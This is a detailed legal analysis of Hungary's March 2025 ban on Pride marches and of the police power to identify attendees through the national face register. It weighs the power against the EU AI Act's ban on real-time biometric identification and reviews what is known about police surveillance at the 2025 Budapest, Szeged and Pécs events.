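# Hungary's 2025 Pride ban and facial recognition of attendees under the EU AI Act

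## What Hungary changed in March 2025 and how its police match faces

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned public assemblies that show or promote homosexuality or gender change to people under 18. The target was Budapest Pride, the capital's annual LGBTQ march. The same act made taking part in a banned assembly an infraction, an offence less serious than a crime, and let the police use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any infraction.

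The timing turned a dispute about freedom of assembly into a dispute about the EU's AI Act as well. That law's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has a few narrow exceptions, had applied since 2 February 2025. The Hungarian provisions took effect ten weeks later, before any court had interpreted the ban. Four civil society groups, writing in EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025), called Hungary a test case for how seriously the EU would enforce its own rules. (EDRi, or European Digital Rights, is a network of digital rights organisations and was one of the four.)

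### From the child protection law to the Pride ban

The ban builds on the child protection law of June 2021, which parliament passed by 157 votes to 1 while several opposition parties boycotted the vote. The law began as a bill on harsher penalties for sexual offences against children, and a late amendment added rules on homosexuality and gender. Those rules, now in section 6/A of the Child Protection Act, forbid making pornography accessible to under-18s, along with anything that promotes or portrays homosexuality, a change of sex, or an identity that differs from a person's sex at birth. In practice they affected classrooms, broadcasters, advertisers and bookshops. The authorities fined Líra, one of the country's biggest book distributors, 12 million forints (about €32,000) under them. The EU Court of Justice ruled against the law in April 2026, but it was fully in force in 2025. Before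 the ban, the Assembly Act had no matching ground for prohibiting a march.

Parliament passed the assembly ban in two days. Six members of the governing Fidesz and KDNP parties submitted the bill, Selmeczi, Juhász and colleagues' *Amending Act LV of 2018 on the right of assembly* (2025), at 08:58 on Monday 17 March. The Justice Committee opened its meeting on the bill at 10:05 that morning, according to the minutes, the Hungarian Parliament's *Jegyzőkönyv* (2025). The governing majority then used an extraordinary procedure to schedule the debate and final vote for the next day, as Portfolio reported in *Orbán's Fidesz party submits bill to ban Pride march* (2025). The bill passed by 136 votes to 27. President Tamás Sulyok signed the act within hours, and the official gazette published it that day as the Hungarian Parliament's *Act III of 2025* (2025). The assembly ban and the facial recognition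 clauses took effect on 15 April.

The ban is in section 13/A of the Assembly Act, the Hungarian Parliament's *Act LV of 2018 on the right of assembly* (2018), as amended. It forbids any assembly that violates section 6/A of the Child Protection Act or "presents the core element of a prohibited content". The quoted wording does not require a child to be near the march. The police, who receive notifications of assemblies, may prohibit one in advance if they have valid grounds to think it falls under the ban. Some critics of the law describe this prohibition as mandatory, but the official English translation uses "may" here and "shall" for the neighbouring grounds for prohibition. The difference matters little, because the preceding paragraph of the Act forbids the assembly outright. If a prohibited assembly goes ahead anyway, the police must dissolve it.

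In a smaller change, Act III cut how far ahead organisers can notify the police of an event from three months to one. An organiser who wants to challenge a prohibition in court therefore has to resolve the whole dispute in the last few weeks before the event.

### Fines, prison and the widening of facial recognition

Under section 189(1)(b) of the Infraction Act, a participant in a banned march commits the new infraction only if they came in response to an announcement and took part even though police at the site had explicitly informed them that the assembly was prohibited. Critics' summaries tend to omit the warning requirement, which matters because a face match can place a person at a march but cannot show that they heard the warning.

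The fine runs from 6,500 to 200,000 forints, roughly €16 to €500. Offenders cannot work it off through community service, and courts cannot convert it into confinement. The state collects unpaid fines like tax debts and must spend the money on child protection. The infraction also covers an organiser or leader who circumvents the Assembly Act to hold a prohibited assembly.

EDRi's legal analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition* points out that organisers also risk up to one year in prison, because Section 217/C of the Criminal Code makes it a misdemeanour to organise or announce a prohibited assembly. Act III did not amend the Criminal Code, but the March 2025 amendments let police prohibit more kinds of assembly, so more people can now be prosecuted under Section 217/C.

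The facial recognition clause is a new paragraph (5) in section 56 of the Infraction Act. (The EDRi analysis cites it as section 56/A(5), but the promulgated text has section 56.) The clause allows a court, an infraction authority or the body preparing the case to use facial image analysis to identify a suspect when the perpetrator of an infraction is unknown. Parallel changes to the Facial Image Analysis Act allow the national face register to be used to detect any infraction, however minor, including jaywalking, as civil society groups point out.

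According to EDRi, before 15 April 2025 the police could use facial recognition only for infractions punishable by custody. The text of Act III supports this, as one clause deletes the words "that may be punished by also infraction confinement" from a heading in the Facial Image Analysis Act. Attending a banned Pride carries only a fine, so under the old limit the police could not have run participants' faces through the register, which explains why the two reforms were made together.

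### The government's reasons

The government presented these changes as child protection. The preamble to Act III justifies the assembly ban, the new infraction and the use of the fines on the grounds of protecting children, and describes the penalties as a way to avoid abuses. A press release from Sándor Palace, the president's office, said the aim was to shield children from "unsolicited interfering behaviour and influences" that violate their right to grow up in a family environment that secures their physical, intellectual, emotional and moral development. Government spokesman Zoltán Kovács, quoted in Hungary Today's *Amendment Proposed after Pride March Deemed Contrary to Child Protection Legislation* (2025), stressed that penalties would fall on organisers who mislead the authorities and on people who join banned events despite police warnings.

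A constitutional amendment gave the government's child-protection argument its legal weight. HCLU (2025), a statement by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union objecting to "blanket use" of facial recognition, noted that members of the governing majority submitted the amendment on 11 March, a week before the vote on the assembly ban. Parliament adopted it on 14 April by 140 votes to 21. It gives a child's right to the protection and care needed for physical, mental and moral development precedence over every other fundamental right except the right to life. It also defines a person as either a man or a woman. Freedom of assembly therefore ranked below child protection one day before the ban took effect. A committee amendment to the assembly bill, which the Hungarian Parliament published on 17 March, had already relied on this ranking four weeks before Parliament adopted it.

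András Kádár, co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, answered that no sociological data or scientific evidence suggests that public discussion of sexual minorities harms children. The preamble also gives no reason for extending facial recognition to every infraction, and the official child protection rationale hardly covers infractions such as jaywalking.

### The face register and its two procedures

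Hungary has run a national system for matching still images of faces since 15 March 2016. The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences (the Forensic Institute) took it over in January 2017, according to *Still Image Face Recognition in Hungary* (Gárdonyi, 2020), an account from inside the institute. The Special Service for National Security, the state's technical surveillance agency, runs a separate system for video. The March 2025 amendments concern the still-image system.

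Its reference database consists of biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions of faces that a computer can compare. The pictures come from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and where applicable from criminal and asylum records, so people without a police record can be in it. According to EDRi, the authorities that hold these pictures send each one to the Forensic Institute with a connection code. The institute converts the picture into a template, deletes the picture and stores only the template and the code. Because no names are stored, a successful search produces only a code, which the police must look up in the original database to learn whose face it is.

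In the standard procedure, the police send an image, such as a frame from a surveillance camera, to two expert analysts through a closed system that conceals the case and the requesting body. The analysts work separately, in different rooms, and may first edit a poor image to improve it. The software gives each of them a list of the most similar faces, and a match counts only if both analysts independently reach it. Gárdonyi reports a normal deadline of eight working days. It falls to 24 hours in cases such as a risk to a minor, a severe threat to public security or a "priority law enforcement interest", and to three hours under a special legal order or in a migration crisis.

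Automatic comparison removes the experts. The government proposed it in October 2019 in the Government of Hungary's *T/7690. számú törvényjavaslat egyes eljárások egyszerűsítése és elektronizálása érdekében szükséges törvénymódosításokról* (2019), a long bill on simplifying official procedures. The bill provided for it in online dealings with the state and in the issuing of identity documents as well, but the police themselves could use it only on people whom they stopped for an identity check. Gárdonyi gives the purpose of the police checks as sparing people a trip to the station. In the version that EDRi describes for 2025, which also covers infractions, it works like this:

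1. The police connect directly to the system and send a still image.
2. The software turns the face into a template and compares it with the register.
3. The system returns the connection codes of the five closest matches.
4. The police decide which of the five may be the suspect, and request the photographs behind the codes from the government databases.

Under the Government of Hungary's 2019 text, which later amendments may have altered, the five codes had to go back to the police "without delay". The central system then had to delete the submitted image and its template immediately. The police could use the codes only in the case at hand and had to delete them within 30 days.

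Unless the register holds several photographs of the same person, at least four of the five codes on the list lead to somebody who is not in the picture. The only check on picking the wrong one is the judgement of a police officer who wants to close the case. As evidence of the quality of Hungarian face matching, Gárdonyi cites a quality certificate and a second-best result in a 2019 experiment with 27 countries, but both concern the work of the analysts and don't show how well police officers choose from the list.

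### What the statutes leave open

The wording leaves it unclear which procedure applies to Pride. The new clauses refer to "facial image analysis activities", which the Government of Hungary's 2019 bill distinguished from automatic comparison, defined as comparison by software without an analyst's evaluation. However, Act III removed the reference to confinement from the heading of subtitle 9/A, which in the 2019 bill contains section 12/A, the rule on automatic comparison for the police. EDRi's conclusion that police rely on automatic comparison in all infraction cases from 15 April 2025 therefore looks like the better reading, though it is still an interpretation. EDRi and its partners filed a freedom of information request to check it, and asked the European Commission's AI Office to put the same questions to the Hungarian authorities.

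The law also sets few limits on the source of the pictures. A requesting body may use any facial image "available to, or recorded by" it, which could include images from police video, street cameras or a bystander's phone. The civil society groups understood that stills would come from the footage police commonly record at demonstrations, but they found the law unclear on whether police may film every demonstration and for what purposes. Participants can do little to protect themselves, because the Assembly Act forbids them to cover their faces unless the organiser's notification provided for it and the police took note of it.

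The AI Act question depends largely on timing. The clauses that Act III added require a suspected infraction and an unknown perpetrator, but they set no minimum interval between recording a face and requesting a match. An officer could in principle warn a crowd, film those who stay, and send a still a minute later. The *Pride Q&A* (2025), a guide from the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ), explains that liability for an infraction lapses two years after the event, so the police could also spend many months working through the footage.

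The March 2025 amendments do not authorise real-time recognition, because neither "real-time" nor any equivalent appears in Act III. Simon, Iwańska and colleagues nevertheless write in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* that the law "authorises real-time RBI" (remote biometric identification). The phrase "without delay" in the 2019 bill governs how fast the system answers a request, not how soon the police may make one. The earlier EDRi analysis makes the more defensible claim that section 12/A "does not explicitly preclude" real-time use. Hungarian law allows a fast search for any infraction, with no waiting period before police can request one. The statutes cannot show whether police ever used the search on people who were still in the street.

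### The AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, adopted in 2024, that bans a short list of practices and attaches conditions to others it classes as high-risk. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them covers real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as finding victims of serious crimes. Remote biometric identification means using AI to identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It is real-time if capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. The definition also includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by pausing briefly. Post identification uses material recorded beforehand, and the Act treats it as high-risk but does not ban it. If an officer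 checks a photo from a march against the database a week later, that is post identification, but checking it during the march may fall under the ban.

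## Whether this counts as prohibited real-time identification

The AI Act's ban on real-time identification by police in public places is in Article 5(1)(h). The argument that Hungary breached it has four premises:

1. When Hungarian police match marchers' faces against the national register, they identify them in real time.
2. They do this for law enforcement, even though attending a banned march is only an infraction.
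3. None of the ban's three exceptions applies.
4. A national law that permits such use breaches the AI Act even if the police never act on it.

If there were proof that police had run a live search on a crowd of marchers, the first three premises would be enough. Civil society groups also needed the last premise because they made their case before the march, when they could rely only on the statutes.

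The other elements of the prohibition are fairly easy to establish. Streets and squares are publicly accessible. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a first interpretation from February 2025 that does not bind the courts, treat untargeted filming of a large demonstration with recognition-capable body cameras as remote. Warning people about the cameras does not change this, because people are actively involved only if they consciously step in front of one. An officer who stops a marcher and openly takes a portrait might fall outside the definition of remote identification, but nobody expected the police to collect images of faces at Pride that way.

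### How much delay is too much

The definition of real-time identification in Article 3(42) of the AI Act does not set how many minutes make a delay "significant". Under the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, real-time systems use "live" or "near-live" material. Post identification uses pictures or video that existed before the police used the system on the people shown, and compares them only after a significant delay.

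In paragraph 310 of its guidelines, the European Commission suggests as a rule of thumb that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. For example, screening all visitors as they arrive at a concert is real-time identification. If an incident occurs inside and the police search their footage of the arrivals after the concert to find the offender, that is post identification.

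EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* concludes that automatic comparison should count as real-time identification because it can achieve the same result as a conventional live system. Police can open an infraction case on the spot and, as EDRi understands the procedure, can be connected to the Forensic Institute's system during a demonstration. The law sets no waiting period, so they can submit a still image taken moments earlier.

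The opposing reading is that the Hungarian system does not identify people in real time. It processes one still image at a time, which someone must first select from existing footage. Every search therefore uses material recorded earlier, which resembles the preamble's description of post identification.

Taken literally, this reading would leave almost nothing for the AI Act's ban to cover, since every camera captures a face before software compares it. For identification not to count as real-time, the preamble requires a significant delay as well as earlier material. According to the European Commission, the ban may apply, depending on the circumstances, if police covertly photograph someone with a phone and submit the picture for an immediate search. An officer at a march could do much the same with automatic comparison, so using still photographs does not by itself make a search legal.

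EDRi's argument also has a gap, because EDRi concludes that the system is real-time from the fact that it can work in real time. According to the European Commission, the same devices are increasingly used for both real-time and later identification, so the two are distinguished by timing. The Commission also considered a city that installs cameras capable of live recognition at various places, including some that the LGBT+ community frequents. Installing the cameras is legal, but using them to identify people indiscriminately is not. By the same logic, whether a Hungarian search was real-time depends on how fast it actually was, not on how fast the law allows searches to be.

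EDRi also points to the deterrent effect on marchers, which the AI Act's preamble gives as a reason for banning real-time identification. The effect is plausible, but it does not distinguish real-time from post identification. A fine that arrives three weeks later also deters people, and the EU legislature still chose not to ban post identification.

The shorter joint analysis, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, goes further than the Commission's rule of thumb by treating a search as real-time unless the person has probably left the scene. The Commission wrote only that a delay is significant "at least" when the person has probably left, so a long delay might also be significant when the person is still there.

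It is uncertain whether the police would be carrying out prohibited real-time identification if an officer filmed a marcher and they later matched a still from that footage.

- After five minutes, the marcher is almost certainly still in the procession and officers could walk up to them. This is the clearest case for the ban. The marcher may have moved a few hundred metres, but if "the place" meant the exact spot where the officer filmed, police could identify a whole moving march live, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.
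- After two hours, the answer depends on the event. If the marcher has probably gone home, the search is post identification. If the march has ended in a rally and most people have stayed, a court could go either way.
- After three days, the search is post identification on any reading.

The standard procedure, with its normal deadline of eight working days, would almost always resemble the three-day case. The claim that identification happens in real time therefore depends on automatic comparison and on how quickly the police used it. In a November 2025 submission on freedom of assembly, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two partner organisations wrote that the authorities may identify participants "near-real-time and retrospectively". This roughly describes what the law leaves possible.

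### Infractions and law enforcement

The AI Act defines law enforcement as work by or for police and similar authorities to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties, including protecting against threats to public security. Attending a banned march is not a crime under Hungarian law, so Hungary could argue that the Act's prohibition on real-time identification does not cover searches for people who merely attended.

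EDRi and its partners argue that Hungary's own classification of the offence does not settle whether it is criminal under EU law. The EU Court of Justice uses three criteria to decide this: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the nature of the penalty (case C-439/19, cited in the joint analysis).

EDRi overstates its case on classification when it claims that Hungary's Information Act considers infraction procedures to be criminal procedures. The definition it quotes, in section 3(10a), lists criminal proceedings and infraction proceedings separately, as activities that both fall under "processing for law enforcement purposes". This helps EDRi's argument by showing that Hungary applies its police data rules to infractions. But it does not make an infraction a crime, and the separate listing suggests that Hungarian law distinguishes the two.

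The other two criteria support EDRi's argument better. The fine punishes people rather than compensating anyone. It is fairly mild, since it cannot be converted into confinement. But according to EDRi, the European Court of Human Rights has treated minor offences as criminal, including administrative offences connected with holding an assembly, a situation close to the Hungarian case.

Organisers are a simpler case because organising a prohibited assembly is a crime, so searching for an unknown organiser is law enforcement by any definition. EDRi argues that the same search would capture the faces of everyone nearby, and that the authorities could easily evade the AI Act's ban if it protected organisers but not participants. This argument has some force, but organisers who notify the police of an event have already identified themselves, so the police would rarely need the register to find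 them.

EDRi's last, weaker argument is that the government says it is protecting children, and that EU law treats protecting fundamental interests of society as police work. The passage EDRi quotes from the preamble of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU law on personal data processed by police and criminal justice authorities, refers to threats "which may lead to a criminal offence", and watching a Pride march does not lead to one. The law-enforcement premise probably still holds because of the punitive fine and the human rights case law.

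### The exceptions and their safeguards

Police may use real-time identification in public only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
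- to locate or identify a person suspected of a crime on a list in Annex II, if the maximum sentence for that crime in the country concerned is at least four years.

The Annex II list includes terrorism, murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking. It does not include attending or organising a march, and the one-year maximum sentence for organisers would be too short even if it did. The European Commission applies the limits strictly. In one of its examples, police use live facial recognition in a single neighbourhood over one weekend to look for a burglar, working from pictures that resemble a composite based on witness descriptions. The search is targeted but illegal, because burglary is not on the list.

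Even for a permitted purpose, a member state must first pass a law that authorises the use. Paragraphs 2 to 7 of Article 5 then set these conditions:

- Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, within limits of time, place and persons. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can follow later in an emergency.
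- A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete everything.
- Police may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of a match alone.
- They must notify the market surveillance authority, which supervises compliance with the Act, and the data protection authority of each use.
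- The state must set detailed rules for authorisation and supervision, and send them to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.
- The national authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes its own annual report.

The Hungarian clauses require only an infraction and an unknown perpetrator for a search. An infraction authority can request one without a judge's approval, and the law does not limit the search to a specific person the police already have reason to look for. If a search of marchers was real-time and for law enforcement, no exception in the AI Act could permit it.

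Brando Benifei, the Italian MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, relied on this part of the Act when he called the Hungarian plan illegal. Zsiros quotes him in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* as saying that police may not use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters without a link to serious crimes such as homicide or terrorism. Tamás Lattmann, a Hungarian expert in EU law, agreed that the Act forbids their use without such a link.

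Both statements are accurate for real-time identification but not for facial recognition in general. The European Commission gives an example that closely resembles the Hungarian dispute. Police want to identify someone who organised a street protest without notifying the authorities, which is a crime in that country. They take recorded video from street cameras and compare the faces with photographs on social media. The Commission concludes that the AI Act does not prohibit this. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* quotes a more careful comment from Benifei, who said that the law "appears to enable" real-time surveillance.

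### Whether a statute can breach a ban on use

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits "the use" of real-time identification systems. The European Commission infers from this wording that the article applies only to deployers, the bodies that operate such systems. On this view, Hungary could breach the article only by running a facial recognition search, because passing a statute is not operating a system.

The opposite view rests on Article 5(5), which lets member states authorise real-time identification only within the limits of the exceptions. The Commission reads this to mean that national laws may not add further purposes. A Hungarian law that expressly allowed live recognition for infractions would clearly violate it. Two days before the march, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, described the March 2025 amendments as authorising real-time recognition of protesters. The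 amendments contain no such wording, but EDRi considers it enough that they do not specify timing, because a law that does not rule out real-time searches "opens the door" to them.

That silence can also count in Hungary's favour. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, and according to the European Commission, people can rely on Article 5 in national courts and ask for interim injunctions. A Hungarian judge could therefore interpret the face-matching law as excluding live searches, without striking anything down. But a marcher cannot tell from the statutes whether police may search for their face during the march. The Commission cites EU case law under which national legislation must lay down "clear and precise rules" to be proportionate, and the Hungarian clauses do not meet that standard. Such vagueness is more naturally a breach of fundamental rights than of a ban on use, so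 the claim that the statute alone violated Article 5 is the weakest of the four premises.

### The rules for post identification

If the police run the search after the march, a different part of the AI Act applies. Article 26(10), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers targeted searches for people suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must request authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the linked personal data. They may not run untargeted searches without any link to a crime, or make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

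Article 26(10) requires no authorisation when police are identifying a possible suspect for the first time, provided they rely on objective facts that can be checked and that have a direct connection to the offence. This exemption would cover most Pride cases, since identifying an unknown person in footage of a banned march appears to fit it. A marcher's lawyer could reply that an image is not evidence that police gave the warning the infraction requires. Hungary could also argue that Article 26(10) does not apply because it refers to criminal offences. If the exemption covered these cases or the article did not apply, judges would seldom receive a request for authorisation.

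Article 14(5) is less prominent but could matter more in practice. According to the European Commission's summary, police may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Hungary's standard procedure, which uses two analysts, comes close to meeting the requirement, but automatic comparison does not meet it unless a second person checks the officer's choice.

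Under the AI Act's preamble, police should never use post identification, which identifies people from recorded footage, to get round the real-time ban. They should use it only in a targeted way and on a closed set of legally acquired footage, according to the European Commission's *Recital 95* page. A force that filmed every marcher and searched for all of them the next morning would have trouble arguing that the search was targeted.

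None of these duties applied in 2025, and they still do not apply as of December 2026. Article 26(10) was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this category of high-risk system. Systems already in service by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Hungary's face-matching system is already in service, so its police may have until 2030 unless the system is significantly redesigned. The ban on real-time identification covers both old and new systems and has applied throughout.

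### Police data law, the Charter and Glukhin v. Russia

Other EU law already restricted post identification in 2025. Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The joint analysis by EDRi and its partners cites guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under that guidance, strict necessity rules out processing "of a general or systematic nature". A power to search a national face register over any infraction is very hard to reconcile with that standard.

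The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the rights to private life, data protection, expression, assembly and non-discrimination. A state may limit these rights only by law, for a legitimate aim, and in a necessary and proportionate way. The joint analysis argues that Hungary fails the legitimate aim requirement, because the European Court of Human Rights has rejected child protection as a reason to suppress LGBT expression. It also cites *Alekseyev v. Russia*, in which the same court found that banning a Pride march and penalising participants violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

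The closest precedent on facial recognition itself is *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the same court decided on 4 July 2023. Russian police had used facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester. According to the European Commission's summary, the court accepted that detecting crime can be a legitimate aim but found both retrospective and live recognition disproportionate, because the protest posed no risk to public order or transport safety. The Commission based its example of the protest organiser on this case. It said in a footnote that it was "questionable" whether retrospective recognition was strictly necessary in the example, even though the organiser had committed a crime.

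The case for identifying someone who peacefully attended a march and faces only a fine is weaker still. Because the Charter must match the Convention's level of protection, *Glukhin* also applies in EU law. It gives marchers a strong argument that does not depend on how soon after filming they were identified. Hungary's best reply would be that protecting children is a more serious aim than enforcing notification rules, but it would still have to show how identifying adults in a crowd protects children.

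Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation or political opinions. This ban offers limited help here because the Hungarian software only looks for similar faces and does not sort people by orientation, although a list of people identified at Pride could invite guesses about their orientation or opinions.

### Benifei's claim about the GDPR

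Benifei also told Zsiros that facial recognition at the march would clearly breach the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. This fits poorly with his main argument, because a single search cannot breach both the GDPR and the AI Act's ban in Article 5(1)(h). The ban can apply only if fining marchers is law enforcement, but when police process data to deal with criminal offences, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. If fining marchers is not law enforcement, the GDPR and its restrictions on biometric data apply, but the ban does not.

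EDRi and its partners avoided the problem by relying on the directive. They warned that people accused of minor offences would have much weaker protection if infractions fell outside the AI Act's ban, though the GDPR would then provide some of the missing protection. Benifei's claim may be stronger for an earlier step, the transfer of photographs from identity card and driving licence records to the face register, because the offices that issue those documents are not obviously doing police work. But his complaint was about the use of the technology at the march.

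## The Budapest march of June 2025 and what is known about facial recognition there

Budapest Pride took place on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, and the police fined nobody for attending. No public evidence shows that they matched marchers' faces against the national register during the march or afterwards, but the available information is too limited to rule it out. A fine from an earlier protest in Szeged raises the suspicion that police had already used facial recognition on a demonstrator.

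### The bans and the Curia's rulings

In June 2025 the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, issued rulings on a separate march that five human rights organisations had planned for 1 June on Andrássy Avenue in central Budapest. The police had prohibited that march, although they had allowed a smaller demonstration in the same place on 17 May. The Curia never ruled on the ban on Budapest Pride itself.

- On 1 June the Curia annulled the prohibition, too late for the march to go ahead that day.
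- The organisers asked to move the march to 28 June, the date of Budapest Pride. The police refused, and by 11 June the Curia had annulled that decision too.
- The police then prohibited the march again, partly on the basis of pictures from earlier Pride parades. This time the Curia sided with the police, eight days before the march was due.

Amnesty International reports that four of the organisations have since taken the police decisions and the Curia's judgments to the European Court of Human Rights.

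On 16 June, Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, announced that the city would hold Pride as a municipal event, reviving an older June celebration of the withdrawal of Soviet troops. He argued that the Assembly Act does not cover municipal events, so the police had no power to prohibit it. The police replied that they would treat it like any other assembly.

The police banned the Budapest march on 19 June. According to Telex's *Police will not initiate proceedings against Budapest Pride participants* (2025), a private individual had notified the police of a march on 28 June, and when they asked the city about the location, the city said it would be holding its own event there at that time. The police concluded that the city's event was really a gathering that the Assembly Act forbids. Their evidence included pictures of men kissing and of drag queens, and one video that did not come from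 a Pride parade.

The organisers did not challenge the ban in court, so it became final the day before the march. A challenge would have fitted badly with Karácsony's position that the police had nothing to ban. Without one, however, no court tested his argument before people had to decide whether to come.

People deciding whether to march received contradictory advice. Justice minister Bence Tuzson warned Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, that he risked a year in prison, threatened participants with fines, and wrote to embassies to say that Pride was banned. Karácsony guaranteed that nobody who came would face reprisals. When asked whether the police would break up the crowd, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said that Hungarians do not hurt each other even when they disagree.

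### The march and its size

The march set off from City Hall Park in the early afternoon. The far-right party Our Homeland had police permission to demonstrate as far as Liberty Bridge, which was on the planned route, so the marchers crossed the Danube by Elisabeth Bridge instead. The police were legally obliged to dissolve the march but let it continue to its closing concert.

Estimates of the crowd differ by a factor of four:

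- The Associated Press put it at around 100,000.
- Amnesty International's *Pride march went ahead despite restrictions* gives about 200,000.
- ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* gives 200,000 to 300,000. (ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, campaigned against the law.)
- The organisers spoke of more than 200,000 at the time, according to Silk (2025), in *Budapest police say won't prosecute Pride participants*. A year later their estimate was 350,000 to 400,000, as reported by Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*.

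The BBC put the 2024 march at 35,000 people, so even the lowest estimate for 2025 is almost three times as large. The 2025 march was the largest Pride the city had seen. The organisers' own estimate grew, which is a reason to be careful with the top of the range.

### Cameras, fines and official statements

On 25 June, before the march, AlgorithmWatch warned in *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) that the government might enforce the ban with real-time face recognition. The day after the march, opposition politicians feared a wave of fines, according to *Record Pride in Budapest could be followed by record penalties* (blue News, 2025).

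The best-documented surveillance was a set of temporary cameras that appeared along the route in the days before the march. Workers began taking them down at Kálvin Square almost as soon as the march ended. The timing strongly suggests that the cameras were there for Pride, but it doesn't show that anyone used them for facial recognition, since cities also put up cameras to manage large crowds.

However, the police would not have needed special cameras, because the Hungarian system works on still images and a frame from any ordinary camera would do. Inspecting the equipment on the lamp posts therefore can't establish whether the police used facial recognition.

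On Monday 7 July the police announced that they would not start proceedings against attendees. They blamed the organisers, who knew of the ban but kept telling people the event was legal. The police believed these statements and the city's role may have led many people to assume they were allowed to take part.

This reason concerns what marchers believed, and the police did not concede that the ban was invalid. Telex's account of the announcement contains nothing about facial recognition. A simpler legal obstacle may also have mattered. Lóránt Horváth, who heads a Hungarian lawyers' association, argued that police at the site had not given the warning that the infraction requires. If he is right, a face match could not have led to a valid fine, so the police had little reason to spend time matching faces for that purpose.

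The police learned of a few people individually. Klára Dobrev, an opposition politician, reported herself. Someone reported the activist Lili Pankotai, and the police opened proceedings against her but closed them by 9 July. Neither case required a search of the face register, because the police already knew both women's names.

In late July the Interior Ministry said that the police did not issue fines based on automated facial recognition and promised that they would not do so in future. This is reassuring about mass fines, but it does not rule out all use of facial recognition. In automatic comparison, a police officer still picks the suspect from the software's list, so the ministry could truthfully say that a resulting fine was not automated. The promise also covers only fines, so the police could identify people without taking further action and still keep it.

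The main gap in the record is whether they did so. No answer to the freedom of information request by EDRi and its partners seems to have been published. No marcher, official or leaked document has publicly described a match from the Budapest march. Because the event was so closely watched, this is some evidence against a search, though a secret one would leave few traces outside the authorities. If the deletion rules in the government's 2019 bill still applied, most of the direct evidence of a search on 28 June would have been deleted by the end of July.

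### The Szeged fine

The strongest sign that police may have used facial recognition against a protester comes from Szeged, a city in southern Hungary. On 29 March 2025, between 100 and 150 people blocked a bridge there in protest against the new assembly rules. One of them was later fined 39,000 forints (about €95) for stepping off the pavement. Officers had not checked his identity at the scene, but identified him afterwards from publicly available video of the protest.

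An employee of TASZ, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, said that the police had probably used facial recognition. The employee inferred this because the police had the man's face on video but had not recorded his name, and still found him. The suspicion is reasonable, but a local officer might have recognised him in such a small crowd, or somebody might have found him on social media.

Police gained the power to use facial recognition for minor infractions like this one only on 15 April. The press reported the fine on 17 April, so police almost certainly identified him either before they had that power or within two days of gaining it. If they used the face register for a pavement offence before 15 April, they broke the Hungarian law then in force.

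They would not necessarily have broken the AI Act's ban, because identifying people from published video after a protest is "post" identification, which the Act allows. The case is more useful as a warning about safeguards, because it suggests that the legal limits on the register may not have worked even before parliament loosened them.

The fine was ordinary. Daily News Hungary's *Widespread fines spark debate over police response to recent protests in Budapest* describes police repeatedly using the same Highway Code rule, which requires pedestrians to walk on the pavement where there is one. The method of identification was unusual, because at the Budapest bridge blockades that spring police normally asked people for their papers. They identified 289 people this way on 25 March. Daily News Hungary's *Budapest police launch proceedings against over 50 protesters after Szabadság bridge blockade*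 reports that they checked 140 people at a blockade of Liberty Bridge and began proceedings against more than 50. When a crowd of a few hundred refuses to leave, an identity check is easier than a face search and gives a more certain result.

### Surveillance at Pécs Pride

Pécs, the only Hungarian city outside the capital with an annual Pride march, held its fifth on 4 October 2025. The police had banned it in September. In this case the organisers challenged the ban in court, but the Curia upheld it. Between 7,000 and 8,000 people attended despite the ban.

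Police cars along the route reportedly carried facial recognition cameras. If those cameras compared faces as the march passed, this would be much closer to what the AI Act bans than anything police are known to have done in Budapest. But no public record shows that they did, and a camera on a police car may only record video. Two days before the march, police officers photographed people recruiting marchers for Amnesty International.

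The police identified 28 people in Pécs and opened proceedings against four, some of whom may have been counter-demonstrators. They also fined some marchers under the Assembly Act's rule against covered faces for refusing to take off their masks.

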